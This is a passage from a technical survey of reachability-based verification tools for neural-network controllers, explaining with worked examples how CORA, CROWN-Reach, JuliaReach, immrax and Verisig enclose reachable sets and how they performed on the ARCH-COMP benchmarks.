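CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight verdicts, and JuliaReach agrees on the four it tried, which all use the middle acceleration. The braking formula gives the same eight answers without evaluating a network. It assumes that the advice is upwards from the first second, and the published results do not list the actual advisories, so the match is only a consistency check. Still, the match suggests that the pilot's response and the initial descent rate largely decide these instances, provided that the networks immediately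 advise against descending.

A falsified verdict here does not mean that the aircraft nearly collide. A near mid-air collision requires separations of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The ten seconds end at τ = 15, which is 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that at τ = 0 the aircraft are at least 100 feet apart vertically, whatever altitude difference and climb rate within the system's range they had 40 seconds earlier.

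That proof assumes that the pilot responds promptly and stays within the permitted accelerations. It no longer held when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed accelerations of up to g/2, or when they let the pilot follow advice up to three seconds old. With such a delay, a pilot told to descend might climb first. The system then switches to "climb", but the pilot may now be following the old order to descend, and the cycle can repeat until the aircraft meet. A rule against reversing the advice more than once restored the proof for a three-second delay, so safety in this case depended on the order in which the modes changed.

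### A mode that never branches

Switching makes verification take more computation when one set of states can lead to several modes, because the tool has to follow them all. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states into 3.65 million cells, used the network verifier Reluplex to find every advisory that could occur in each cell, and followed all of them. Reluplex took 175 hours of processor time.

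The competition's tools avoid the problem because they treat each of the four descent rates separately, the initial altitudes span only 4 feet, and a fixed rule replaces the pilot's choice. The mode can change from second to second, but at each step it is the same for every state in the set. CROWN-Reach also checks at every step that the whole set leads to the same advisory.

The specification covers every choice the pilot might make. Three options each second allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences for each initial state. At the three faster descent rates, the tools found an unsafe sequence, which is enough to show that the specification does not hold. At 19.5 feet per second, they verified the worst and middle rules for choosing an acceleration, but this does not cover every mixture of accelerations, since a stronger climb can lead to different advice a second later. *Formal Verification of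 Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) addresses such open choices directly. It shows that general reachability is undecidable, limits specifications to a bounded form, and tests a parallel algorithm on a variant of VerticalCAS.

VerticalCAS also moves in steps of one second, without differential equations between them, so none of the twelve problems requires a tool to combine differential equations with changing modes. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports several controllers in discrete time, so their developers wrote algorithms specifically for VerticalCAS.

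### A racing car with laser range sensing

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) built a problem that does combine them. A small racing car drives through hallways with right-angled turns at up to 2.4 metres per second. Its two position coordinates, speed and heading obey smooth equations. Ten times a second, the network receives distance readings from a laser scanner, rather than any of these four values, and returns a steering angle.

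The switching comes from the car's laser scanner. The reading for each ray is the perpendicular distance to the wall it hits, divided by the cosine of the ray's angle to that perpendicular. Near a turn, a ray can hit any of four walls, so the formula has four cases. If the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray that points near a corner could hit either of two walls, and the verifier must follow both possibilities. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

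Shallow angles make this worse. Suppose a wall is one metre away and the car turns by one degree. The reading of a ray that pointed straight at the wall changes by about 0.15 millimetres, while the reading of a ray that goes from 75 to 76 degrees from the perpendicular changes by 27 centimetres.

The car had to stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for 7 seconds, from any start in a range 20 centimetres wide. Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig because they could not encode the scanner's cases in the other tools. They cut the range into strips 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide, with a separate proof for each strip. The results depended heavily on the number of rays:

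- with 21 rays, Verisig verified seven of twelve controllers;
- with 41 rays, it failed on one of two controllers and nearly verified the other, finishing all but 2 of 100 strips at an average of 3.3 hours each;
- with 61 rays, it verified neither of two controllers.

Only about a tenth of the computing time went on following the network. The rest went on the plant, especially the model of the scanner, which has 1,081 rays. The average number of paths per strip stayed below three, so even a little branching added a lot of computing time. Thin strips reduce branching but require many more proofs.

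Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car with all twelve 21-ray controllers. With most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs ended without a crash, compared with 76 in the unmodified hallway. Two of the controllers that Verisig had verified crashed in 18 of their 20 combined runs there.

The proofs were correct about the model, but none of its four cases covers reflective surfaces. When a ray hits one, the scanner may report that there is no wall in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues dropped five random rays near the corner in simulation and saw similar crashes. One of the two verified controllers was then safe in only 24 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 83 per cent for the best of the four controllers they tested this way. They could not train a network that handled the missing rays.

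### A reactor with four modes

Jiang (2023), in *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems*, put neural networks in charge of plants whose own equations switch. One is a simplified nuclear reactor with two cooling rods, only one of which can be inserted at a time. The temperature x follows a different equation in each mode:

- no rod: x' = 0.1x − 50;
- first rod: x' = 0.1x − 56;
- second rod: x' = 0.1x − 60;
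- shutdown: x' = 0.

In the original hybrid automaton, a rod goes in when the temperature reaches 550 degrees and comes out at 510, then has to rest for 20 seconds. Jiang computed the automaton's reachable set and found it safe. She then trained a small network on two million examples to make the same decisions from the temperature, the two rest times and the current mode. The network was 92.45 per cent accurate. The closed loop calls the network once a second, and the temperature must stay between 500 and 560 degrees.

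The simulated runs stayed safe, but the reachability analysis was inconclusive. A hand calculation explains why. The reactor starts without rods at 510 to 520 degrees, and its distance above 500 grows by a factor of e^(0.1t) in t seconds. After 9 seconds the hottest run is at 549 degrees, and no run needs a rod yet. After 10 seconds the temperatures range from 527 to 554, and only the hot runs need a rod.

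Jiang's method passes this whole range to the network, finds several possible decisions, and creates a branch for each that keeps the full range of temperatures. So the branch without a rod contains the run at 554 degrees, which rises above 560 a second later, and the branch with the second rod contains the run at 527, which drops below 500 in just over 3 seconds. A controller that followed the automaton's rules would produce neither run. The method would remove both by keeping only the hot temperatures in the branches with a rod and only the cool ones in the branch without.

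The analysis had a single branch for the first ten steps. Over the next six steps, the number of branches grew from 3 to 38. Jiang's other example, a thermostat with a neural controller, also looked safe in simulation, but the computed set crossed the lower temperature limit. That analysis had at most 12 branches. Both examples are very small by the competition's standards, with at most four variables, linear equations and at most 40 hidden neurons.

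### What a suite with few jumps cannot test

When a set of states straddles a guard, a tool has to split the set, apply the reset to the part that jumps, and follow both parts. Later it must choose between merging them, which adds states that no run reaches, and keeping them separate, which adds branches. The reactor shows that results can depend heavily on how well a tool handles these steps. The competition's twelve problems hardly test this, so two tools with the same results on all of them could perform very differently on a walking robot, whose feet strike the ground at times that depend on its state.

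The suite also affects what developers build. CORA's and JuliaReach's special algorithms for VerticalCAS were reasonable for a single unusual problem, but they do not provide general support for neural controllers with modes. If several benchmarks needed such support, developers would have more reason to add it.

A third loss is that failures are harder to diagnose. Bak and colleagues' tank generator can vary the switching and the continuous equations separately, but the neural suite has no equivalent. CartPole is hard partly because its network issues so many commands, and docking partly because its speed limit is nonlinear, but no two problems differ only in how often the plant switches.

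Experiments on shielding already use three suitable plants that jump or switch: a bouncing ball, a DC-DC converter and an oil pump. Sasaki and colleagues call for "richer plant dynamics" in future benchmarks, which could include these plants. The racing car would also be useful because its difficulty is adjustable. Adding laser rays creates more cases for a tool to follow without changing the car's equations of motion.

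## How do verification tools work out where a neural controller can lead?

In principle, two existing tools, one for neural networks and one for differential equations, are enough to enclose the reachable set of a closed loop. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021), which describes the method behind JuliaReach, explains that each tool's output set becomes the other's input set once per control period. The hard part is choosing the shape of these sets, because every state that a simple shape wrongly includes becomes a starting state for the next step.

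### One control period at a time

The method that CORA uses comes from Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*. For a plant x' = f(x, u, w) with a disturbance w, it goes through these steps:

1. Start with a set X that contains every possible state at the moment the controller reads the plant.
2. Compute a set U that contains the network's output for every state in X.
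3. Combine X and U into one set of pairs (x, u).
4. Let the plant flow for one control period with the command held constant, which means adding the equation u' = 0. Compute a set that contains all states at the end of the period, and further sets that contain all states in between.
5. Discard u, use the set at the end as the new X, and repeat until the time horizon.
6. Compare all the computed sets with the specification.

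A robot could hit an obstacle between two readings, so tools also need sets for the times in between. They usually divide the control period into shorter time steps and compute one set for each. Specialists call this chain of sets a flowpipe.

A tool must show that no set in the flowpipe overlaps the unsafe states to verify a safety specification, and that an entire set lies inside the goal to verify a reach specification. In the unicycle benchmark, the car reaches the goal only at the last moment, so JuliaReach evaluates the set at exactly 10 seconds. A set covering the whole last time step would also contain slightly earlier states that are still outside the goal.

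Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove by induction that such a loop is sound. The first set contains all initial states. If the set at one reading contains all reachable states and the next step loses none, the set at the next reading also contains all reachable states. A coarse step can therefore prevent the tool from finding a proof, but it can't lead to a false proof.

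Verifiers don't need flowpipes for plants that move in discrete steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used network verifier, treats the plant and network as a single function that maps each state to the next. The verifier bounds the function's output over the current set of states, then repeats the calculation from the resulting set.

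### What a box leaves out

For example, suppose the network u = −ReLU(x) controls the plant x' = u, with a control period of 0.5 seconds and an initial x anywhere between 1 and 2. Because x is positive, the network outputs −x. Holding that command for half a second takes x to x − 0.5x = 0.5x. The exact reachable set is therefore [0.5, 1] after one period and [0.25, 0.5] after two.

The simplest tool would store only a range for each variable, which amounts to a box. Its calculation goes as follows:

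- In the first period, x lies in [1, 2] and u in [−2, −1]. The lowest possible result is 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0 and the highest is 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5, so the new set is [0, 1.5].
- In the second period, x lies in [0, 1.5] and u in [−1.5, 0], which gives [−0.75, 1.5].

From then on, the lower limit drops by another 0.75 every period and the upper limit stays at 1.5. In reality, x shrinks towards zero and never becomes negative, but this calculation could not prove either.

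The error comes from pairing values that never occur together. The result 0 comes from combining x = 1 with the command −2, which the network gives only at x = 2. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) makes the same criticism of tools that pass plain intervals from the network to the plant.

The remedy is to express the state and the command in terms of a shared unknown. Let x = 1.5 + 0.5a, where a can be anything from −1 to 1. Then u = −1.5 − 0.5a, and after one period

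x + 0.5u = 0.75 + 0.25a,

which ranges over exactly [0.5, 1]. The next period is exact too, because the new x still depends on the same a.

If a tool made its set 1 per cent too wide at each command, and the closed loop did not shrink it, the errors would compound and the set would be about 145 times too wide after CartPole's 500 commands.

### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

The expression 1.5 + 0.5a is a zonotope in one dimension. In general, a zonotope consists of all points

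c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q,

where c is the centre, the vectors g₁ to g_q are its generators, and each factor β can be anything from −1 to 1. In two dimensions, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. A zonotope passes through a layer's weights and offsets exactly.

The activation function is harder to handle. A ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative is a straight line, so it causes no error. If the input z can range from l < 0 to r > 0, no single line fits, so the zonotope method encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines, λz and λ(z − l), with λ = r/(r − l). It uses the line halfway between them and adds a new generator to cover the distance to either side.

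Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the factors. For example, the points (a, a²) with a between −1 and 1 form an arc, which ordinary zonotopes cannot represent because they are always convex. Polynomial zonotopes let Kochdumper and colleagues approximate each neuron by a quadratic function instead of a line.

To see the difference, let the earlier plant start anywhere between −1 and 1. Negative states stay where they are, because the ReLU returns zero, and positive ones are halved. The straight lines enclosing the ReLU are z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. The quadratic approximation is (z + 1)²/4, which is never too low and at most 1/4 too high, so its error band is half as wide. After one period, the methods give these sets:

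| Method | Lowest x | Highest x |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | −1.5 | 1 |
| Zonotope with straight lines | −1 | 0.75 |
| Polynomial zonotope with a quadratic | −1 | 0.625 |
| True reachable set | −1 | 0.5 |

The quadratic can lose its advantage when the tool computes a range from its set. Finding the exact limits of a polynomial zonotope for every neuron takes too long, so Kochdumper and colleagues use a quick formula that treats each term separately. In this example, the formula would return 0.75 instead of 0.625 because it ignores the dependence between x and x². The curved set is still more precise to carry into the next step.

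Polynomial zonotopes also grow quickly. One layer of quadratics can turn ten generators with shared factors into 65, and a second layer can turn those into 2,210. The tool keeps the number down by merging duplicates and enclosing small generators in a simpler shape, which adds some error. For deep networks, it can also switch from quadratics to straight lines after the first few layers.

Kochdumper and colleagues keep the same factors in the state and command sets, so the two can partly cancel when step 3 combines them, as x and 0.5u did above. They report that JuliaReach loses some of the connections between the two sets when it converts its description of the plant's state into a zonotope for the network. The criticism is well informed, since one of the colleagues, Schilling, also develops JuliaReach. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*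 (2023) avoids the loss for discrete-time systems by labelling each factor with a symbol and keeping the symbols throughout the loop.

### Taylor models for the plant

Most plants have no formula for their state after one control period. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach therefore describe the flow with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that contains its error. The polynomial is a function of time and the state at the start of the step, so it preserves how later states depend on that starting state.

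*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses the same approach in DiffReach, a tool for graphics processors, and describes how to find p and I. To illustrate the approach, let the plant be x' = −x, with a time step of 0.1 seconds and a starting state x₀ between 1 and 2.

1. Start with the guess x(t) = x₀. Put it into the right-hand side of the equation and integrate, which gives x₀(1 − t). Doing this again gives p = x₀(1 − t + t²/2).
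2. Guess an error interval, say I = [−0.001, 0.001].
3. Put p + I into the right-hand side and integrate once more. The result is p − x₀t³/6 plus an error of at most 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 either way. Since x₀t³/6 is at most 0.00034, the new error lies in [−0.00044, 0.0001].
4. The new interval lies inside the guess, which proves that the true solution stays within p + I. If it did not, the tool would try a wider guess.

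This works for sines and products of variables too, and the error interval is usually tiny when the time step is short. But the polynomials can have many terms. For a plant with 12 state variables, such as the quadrotor, a full polynomial of degree 3 in those variables and time has 560 terms, and each state variable needs its own polynomial.

Tools therefore keep the polynomials short. JuliaReach's 2026 settings use degree 3 or 5 in time but only degree 1 in the starting state. Shen and Chou use linear polynomials, optionally with a few products of time and the starting state. These restrictions reduce the computation per step, but more of the plant's nonlinearity ends up in the error interval, which doesn't record how the error depends on the starting state.

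A higher degree does not always help. A Taylor series is accurate near the point around which it is calculated, but it may fail further out. Xie and Alanwar demonstrate this with the function

1/(1 + 25x²) = 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …

At x = 0.1, each term of the Taylor series is a quarter the size of the one before. At x = 1, each term is 25 times the size of the one before, so adding terms makes the approximation worse. For x between −1 and 1, the degree-10 Taylor over-approximation is 30 million times as wide as the true set. Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, and the resulting over-approximation is only 1.3 times as wide as the true set.

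Steep sigmoid functions cause the same problem on wide sets, so this could help with controllers that blend smoothly between behaviours. Xie and Alanwar's proofs apply to plants that move in discrete steps. Extending them to continuous time requires additional bounds on each step's error and on the states between steps.

ReachNN also fits a polynomial over the whole set, but it fits the polynomial to the network as a whole. Huang and colleagues evaluate the network on a regular grid of inputs and combine the values into a Bernstein polynomial, a weighted average whose weights vary with the input. For the ReLU on [−1, 1], a grid of three points gives (x + 1)²/4, the same quadratic as before. They then bound the error using a limit on how fast the network's output can change. The method works for networks that mix activation functions, but the grid grows quickly with the number of inputs. A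 polynomial of degree 3 in every input needs 256 grid points for four inputs and almost 17 million for twelve.

### Linear bounds on the whole network

CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models for the plant with CROWN for the network. CROWN finds two linear functions of the network's input that serve as lower and upper bounds on its output. It works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron's activation function with a line above or below it, depending on whether that neuron raises or lowers the output.

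The earlier network h(x) = 3·max{0, −x} − 3·max{0, x} shows what this achieves. The plant is x' = u, the control period is 0.1 seconds, and x starts between −1 and 1. Each ReLU lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. To find an upper bound for h, take the upper line for the first ReLU, which has a positive weight, and the lower line for the second, which has a negative one:

3(−x/2 + 1/2) − 3(x/2) = −3x + 1.5.

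The lower bound is −3x − 1.5 by the same reasoning. After one period, x + 0.1u lies within 0.15 of 0.7x, which gives the set [−0.85, 0.85]. The true set is [−0.7, 0.7]. Using only the fact that u lies between −3 and 3 would give [−1.3, 1.3].

Each of the three sets changes by its own constant factor in every further period. After 5 seconds, the linear bounds would confine x to within about 0.0003 of zero, while the intervals would extend about 500,000 on either side of zero. The linear bounds are far from exact but tight enough to show that the loop is stable.

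A zonotope would give the same bounds for this network, because it has only one hidden layer. With more layers, CROWN is often tighter. According to Shen and Chou, methods that work forwards choose the lines for each layer without regard to the layers after it, and the errors add up. Working backwards takes the later layers into account with moderately more computation.

When CROWN's two linear bounds are parallel, they form a simple Taylor model, a linear polynomial plus an error interval. DiffReach therefore requires CROWN to use the same slope for both bounds. CROWN normally takes a box as input, so DiffReach adds the formula for the current state as an extra layer at the front of the network. The bounds then use the same unknowns as the plant's Taylor model, so matching terms in the two can cancel.

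Shen and Chou contrast this with earlier tools, including CROWN-Reach, which they say typically reduce the Taylor model to intervals before passing it to the network. In the competition report, CROWN-Reach's developers instead write that their tool combines the Taylor models and linear bounds "symbolically". The disagreement matters because an interval at this point would bring back the error of the box example. As of the 2026 report, the developers' paper on the algorithm was still in preparation, but the code is public.

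Keeping connections over many periods takes a lot of computation. For a plant in discrete time, CROWN can bound all the steps together, from the last back to the first. Shen and Chou found that this gave slightly tighter sets than DiffReach, which works one step at a time, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster.

### Differential equations for the bounds

immrax treats the limits of a box as variables that move. It constructs a larger system of differential equations, called an embedding system, whose variables are the lower and upper limits of the original ones. A plant with n variables gives 2n equations. Solving them once, from a single starting point, yields a box for every moment.

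If the network in the example with u = −ReLU(x) responds continuously, as immrax assumes, the lower limit l follows l' = −ReLU(l) and the upper limit r follows r' = −ReLU(r). The interval [1, 2] then becomes [0.61, 1.21] after half a second. This is exact for continuous feedback, but with sample-and-hold the set is [0.5, 1].

This approach is very fast, but boxes suit some motions badly. Without its rotating weight, TORA's cart on a spring follows x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁. Its state moves in a circle, so any set of states rotates without changing size. A rotated box no longer fits in an upright box of the same size, so the embedding system must keep enlarging the upright box. If both sides start equally wide, their width grows by a factor of e^t. The box is 535 times wider after one full turn and about 485 million times wider after the benchmark's 20 seconds.

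For most of its 2026 benchmarks, including TORA, immrax therefore used a newer method based on polytopes, which are shapes whose flat faces can sit at any angle. Sasaki and colleagues explain that the method linearises the system around a central run, so the faces can turn with the motion. Like DiffReach, it uses CROWN with the same slope for the upper and lower bounds.

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with immrax's interval method on a quadrotor. immrax was slightly faster but produced much wider sets. In up to 95 per cent of cases, its numbers overflowed and the set became infinite. This result does not apply to the polytope method.

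### Verisig turns the network into a hybrid automaton

The methods so far use one technique for the plant and another for the network. Verisig converts the network into a hybrid automaton, so that a single tool for hybrid systems can analyse everything. This is possible because the sigmoid function solves a simple differential equation. Let

s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Differentiating gives

s'(x) = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))².

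Since 1 − s = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)), the right-hand side is the product of s and 1 − s. Therefore

s' = s(1 − s).

To calculate s(x) for a given input x, Ivanov and colleagues introduce an artificial time t and define g(t) = s(tx). At t = 0, g equals s(0) = 0.5 whatever the input. By the chain rule, it then follows

g' = x·g(1 − g),

and at t = 1 it equals s(x). A flow lasting one unit of artificial time has thus computed the neuron's output.

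A whole layer works the same way, with one such equation per neuron. Each layer becomes a mode of the automaton. The guard t = 1 triggers the jump to the next mode, and the reset does three things:

- it calculates the next layer's inputs from the current outputs, using the weights and offsets;
- it sets every g back to 0.5;
- it sets t back to zero.

After the last hidden layer, the reset calculates the command. The plant's variables must stay constant throughout, because the artificial time is not part of the plant's motion.

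Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a network that has two inputs and two neurons:

u = 3s(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) + 5s(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2),

where y₁ lies in [2, 3] and y₂ in [1, 2]. All the weights are positive, so the lowest inputs give the lowest output and the highest inputs the highest. The output range is therefore about [5.69, 6.49], and the variable u in the automaton's final mode has exactly this range.

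Converting the network into an automaton adds no error, so any over-approximation comes from Flow*, the tool that analyses the automaton using Taylor models. Extra layers add modes to the automaton but no variables, and Ivanov and colleagues found that analysis time grew linearly with the network's depth. A method based on integer optimisation was faster for small or shallow networks, but its time grew exponentially with depth.

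Wide layers are more of a problem because each neuron in a layer needs two variables, one for g and one for its input. A sigmoid network with the cruise controller's five layers of 20 neurons would need seven modes and 40 variables, plus one each for the artificial time and the command. The conversion also works for the hyperbolic tangent, which satisfies s' = 1 − s², but not for the ReLU, which has a kink at zero. A successor, Verisig 2.0, drops the conversion and passes Taylor models through the network directly.

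### Splitting the initial set

If the computed set is too wide, a tool can cut the initial set into smaller boxes and analyse each one separately. The specification holds if it holds for every box.

Plain intervals gave [0, 1.5] instead of [0.5, 1] in the first example. Cutting the initial range [1, 2] in half gives [0.25, 1] for the lower half and [0.5, 1.25] for the upper half, so the combined range is [0.25, 1.25]. With ten pieces, it is [0.45, 1.05]. The excess shrinks in proportion to the width of the pieces.

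A well-placed cut can remove the error completely. When the same plant starts in [−1, 1], all the error in the zonotope method comes from the kink in the ReLU at zero, and cutting there leaves a straight line on each side. Splitting at every neuron whose input can have either sign would make the analysis of any ReLU network exact. But as Kochdumper and colleagues note, the number of sets can double with each neuron, so 100 neurons could give more than 10³⁰ sets.

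Splitting also helps when a network behaves differently in different parts of the initial set. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, a weak car has to back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the opposite one. Ivanov and colleagues found that their network gave very different commands depending on where the car started, so they divided the starting positions, from −0.6 to −0.4, into 13 ranges, with the narrowest near the ends.

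The computation needed rises steeply with the number of variables, because cutting each side of a box into k pieces gives kⁿ boxes in n dimensions. Ten pieces per side make 100 boxes for two variables and a million for six. Variables with a single known starting value do not add to n. The quadrotor has twelve variables, but only its three positions and three velocities start with any uncertainty.

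Developers therefore split only the variables where it helps most. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach splits the three positions into eight pieces each and one of the velocities into two, which makes 1,024 boxes. Splitting all six variables into eight would make 262,144. For TORA's ReLU controller, CROWN-Reach splits only the cart's position and velocity and uses 12 boxes, while JuliaReach splits all four variables and needs 240. A method that bounds the network's output more tightly can thus greatly reduce the number of boxes needed.

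The boxes are independent, so a computer with many processors can analyse them at the same time. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, cutting the initial set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the computed set by 70 per cent and only slightly more than doubled the time.

Splitting helped less for a robot arm with ten joints. Along one axis, the computed range for the end of the arm was 1.23 wide without splitting, 0.98 with 64 boxes and 0.90 with 512. In 100,000 simulated runs, the end of the arm covered a range of 0.63, so at most 0.27 of the 0.90 was error. Just halving the range of each joint's velocity would have required 1,024 boxes.

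Tools can also choose the splits automatically. CORA splits the initial set recursively to verify the navigation benchmark's standard controller, so it can make more splits in the parts that need them. The symbolic zonotope method decides where to split by using its labelled factors, which still show how the current set depends on the initial one.

### When a set meets a guard

When a jump depends on the state rather than on the controller's clock, part of the reachable set may have jumped while the rest has not.

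The bouncing ball shows what a tool has to do. If the ball starts between 7 and 10 metres up, the earliest possible landing is after 1.195 seconds and the latest after 1.428. For those 0.233 seconds, the set straddles the guard, and the tool has to proceed as follows:

1. Find every time step in which the flowpipe touches the floor.
2. Intersect the set with the guard to find the states that can jump. These have p = 0 and a downward speed between 11.72 and 14.01 metres per second.
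3. Apply the reset, which gives an upward speed between 9.96 and 13.59.
4. Follow the balls that have bounced as a new branch. Keep following the others too, but only where p ≥ 0, so that none passes through the floor.

The second step usually adds error. A zonotope cut by a plane is generally no longer a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose the piece in a new one, which also contains states outside the intersection.

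The tool also introduces an error if it records the ranges of landing times and speeds but not how the two are related. Balls from lower starts land earlier and more slowly. Without that information, the set includes a ball that lands after 1.195 seconds at 14.01 metres per second, which is impossible. By 1.428 seconds, this ball could be 2.90 metres above the floor, while no real ball is higher than 2.38 metres.

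Shorter time steps preserve more of the connection, because each step covers only a narrow range of landing times and speeds. But every step that touches the guard can produce its own branch. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the first bounce produces 24 branches. The random loss of speed spreads the next landing in each branch over at least 0.28 seconds, or 28 steps, so two bounces could produce more than 650 branches.

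To prevent this, a tool can merge the branches, at the price of false states such as the motionless ball in mid-air.

A neural controller adds its own calculation to every branch. In Mountain Car, the position cannot drop below −1.2, and the model switches modes when the car reaches that limit. Ivanov and colleagues report that this branching slowed down the analysis for starts near either end of the initial range. Analyzing starts from −0.41 to −0.40 took 1,336 seconds, while a range twice as wide in the middle, from −0.50 to −0.48, took 465 seconds.

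Splitting the initial set can reduce the branching. If the ball starts between 7 and 7.1 metres up, all first landings fall within 0.009 seconds of each other, so the set crosses the guard in one or two time steps instead of 24. Covering the full range of heights this way takes 30 analyses. Splitting helps little at the second bounce, though, because the ball loses a random amount of speed at the first bounce, even if its starting height is known exactly.

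## What have the tools proved, and what decides whether a proof succeeds?

In 2026 the four tools together decided 21 of the competition's 23 instances. The specification holds in 14 of these and fails in 7. The remaining two instances, spacecraft docking and CartPole, have only partial proofs.

The table gives the results Sasaki and colleagues report, with computing times in seconds. "Partial" means the tool proved the specification for a smaller set of initial states than the benchmark requires. A dash means there is no reported result. immrax has its own version of each problem, in which the network responds continuously.

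| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.5 | verified, 0.12 |
| TORA, stay in box | verified, 9.0 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 66 | – |
| TORA, reach goal, tanh | verified, 2.4 | verified, 5.9 | verified, 0.12 | verified, 0.04 |
| TORA, reach goal, sigmoid | verified, 4.7 | verified, 7.1 | verified, 0.15 | verified, 0.04 |
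| Unicycle | verified, 8.0 | verified, 10.5 | verified, 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 | verified, 0.6 | verified, 4.1 | falsified, 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67 | verified, 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | falsified, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | falsified, 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control | verified, 5.2 | verified, 3.2 | verified, 7.2 | contradictory, 0.9 |
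| Quadrotor | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | partial, 9.5 | – |
| Docking | unknown, 95 | – | partial, 7.5 | – |
| Navigation, standard training | verified, 412 | verified, 135 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, training on sets | verified, 2.3 | verified, 22 | verified, 7.6 | verified, 33 |
| CartPole | partial, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |
| VerticalCAS (8 instances) | all decided, at most 0.22 each | all decided, at most 0.39 each | 4 decided, at most 0.02 each | – |

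The developers' tables mark partial proofs in different ways. CORA's table uses a tick with an asterisk for CartPole. JuliaReach's 2025 table uses question marks for the quadrotor and docking, although the times beside them are for successful proofs with smaller initial sets. In 2024, JuliaReach's table marked the same two results with ticks. Only the marking changed, so a count of ticks would wrongly suggest that JuliaReach lost two proofs in 2025.

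Every falsification took less than 7 seconds, while the proofs took from a millisecond to 58 minutes. A good guess at where to start is often enough to find a violation. For the airplane and the double pendulum, JuliaReach's developers started from the highest value of every uncertain variable.

The airplane instance has little chance of meeting its specification. Its three orientation angles can start anywhere from 0 to 1 radian and must not exceed 1, so some runs start exactly at the limit. The sideways position must also stay within 1 unit of its starting value. If all three angles and all three velocities start at 1, the initial sideways speed is 1.27, and a plane coasting without control would cross that position limit after 0.79 seconds. Under the network's control, the plane crosses it within 0.7 seconds.

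The falsifications vary in rigor. JuliaReach and CORA enclose the violating run in a computed set. CROWN-Reach found most of its violations by ordinary simulation, but CORA confirmed every one of them.

### Why the organisers do not rank the tools

Sasaki and colleagues want to present the range of existing methods, and they warn that the choice of benchmarks was a compromise that may favour some tools over others. The results support this warning, because the ranking of the tools changes from one instance to the next. CORA was 104 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but CROWN-Reach verified a double pendulum instance that CORA could not. On the navigation task, CROWN-Reach was three times faster than CORA for one controller and ten times slower for the other.

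Which tool is faster can change even within a single benchmark. The 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues includes results for NNV, which represents sets of states with shapes called star sets. For TORA's ReLU controller, NNV took 25 seconds and JuliaReach took 232. For the other two controllers, NNV split the initial set into hundreds of pieces and took 64 and 118 seconds, while JuliaReach needed no splitting and finished in under half a second each time. How the two tools compare on a suite therefore depends partly on how many of its controllers use ReLU.

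The times also depend on how each tool uses the server's 64 cores. CROWN-Reach analyses the pieces of an initial set in parallel. JuliaReach analysed TORA's 240 boxes one after another, so much of its 66 seconds may be due to its not having been programmed to run them in parallel, rather than to a weakness of the method.

Very short run times vary too much to be very informative. immrax took 0.005 seconds on the single pendulum in 2025 and 0.028 seconds in 2026, although its developers report no change to the method. CROWN-Reach's longer run times are much more stable. It took between 3,465 and 3,485 seconds on the quadrotor each year from 2024 to 2026.

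### What has changed since 2022

*ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) describes a round with four tools and ten benchmarks. CORA and POLAR took part for the first time. POLAR passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer. In 2023, with the same problems, two of the three tools could verify more instances than the year before, according to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. The 2024 round added the navigation and CartPole benchmarks.

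The tools have since solved few new instances. From 2024 to 2025, the returning tools gained only one, CORA's proof for the standard navigation controller. From 2025 to 2026, the verified, falsified and unknown instances stayed essentially the same. This is partly because few instances remain to be solved, but CORA still returns unknown on the double pendulum and JuliaReach still has only a partial result on the quadrotor, as in 2024.

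The times have changed more, as these examples in seconds show:

| Tool and instance | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach, double pendulum, "less robust" | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 |
| JuliaReach, TORA, stay in box | 184 | 232 | 66 |
| JuliaReach, unicycle | 37 | 16 | 7 |
| JuliaReach, navigation, training on sets | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| CORA, quadrotor | 215 | 30 | 33 |
| CORA, navigation, standard training | unknown after 8 | 423 | 412 |
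| NNV, single pendulum | 471 | 99 | did not take part |

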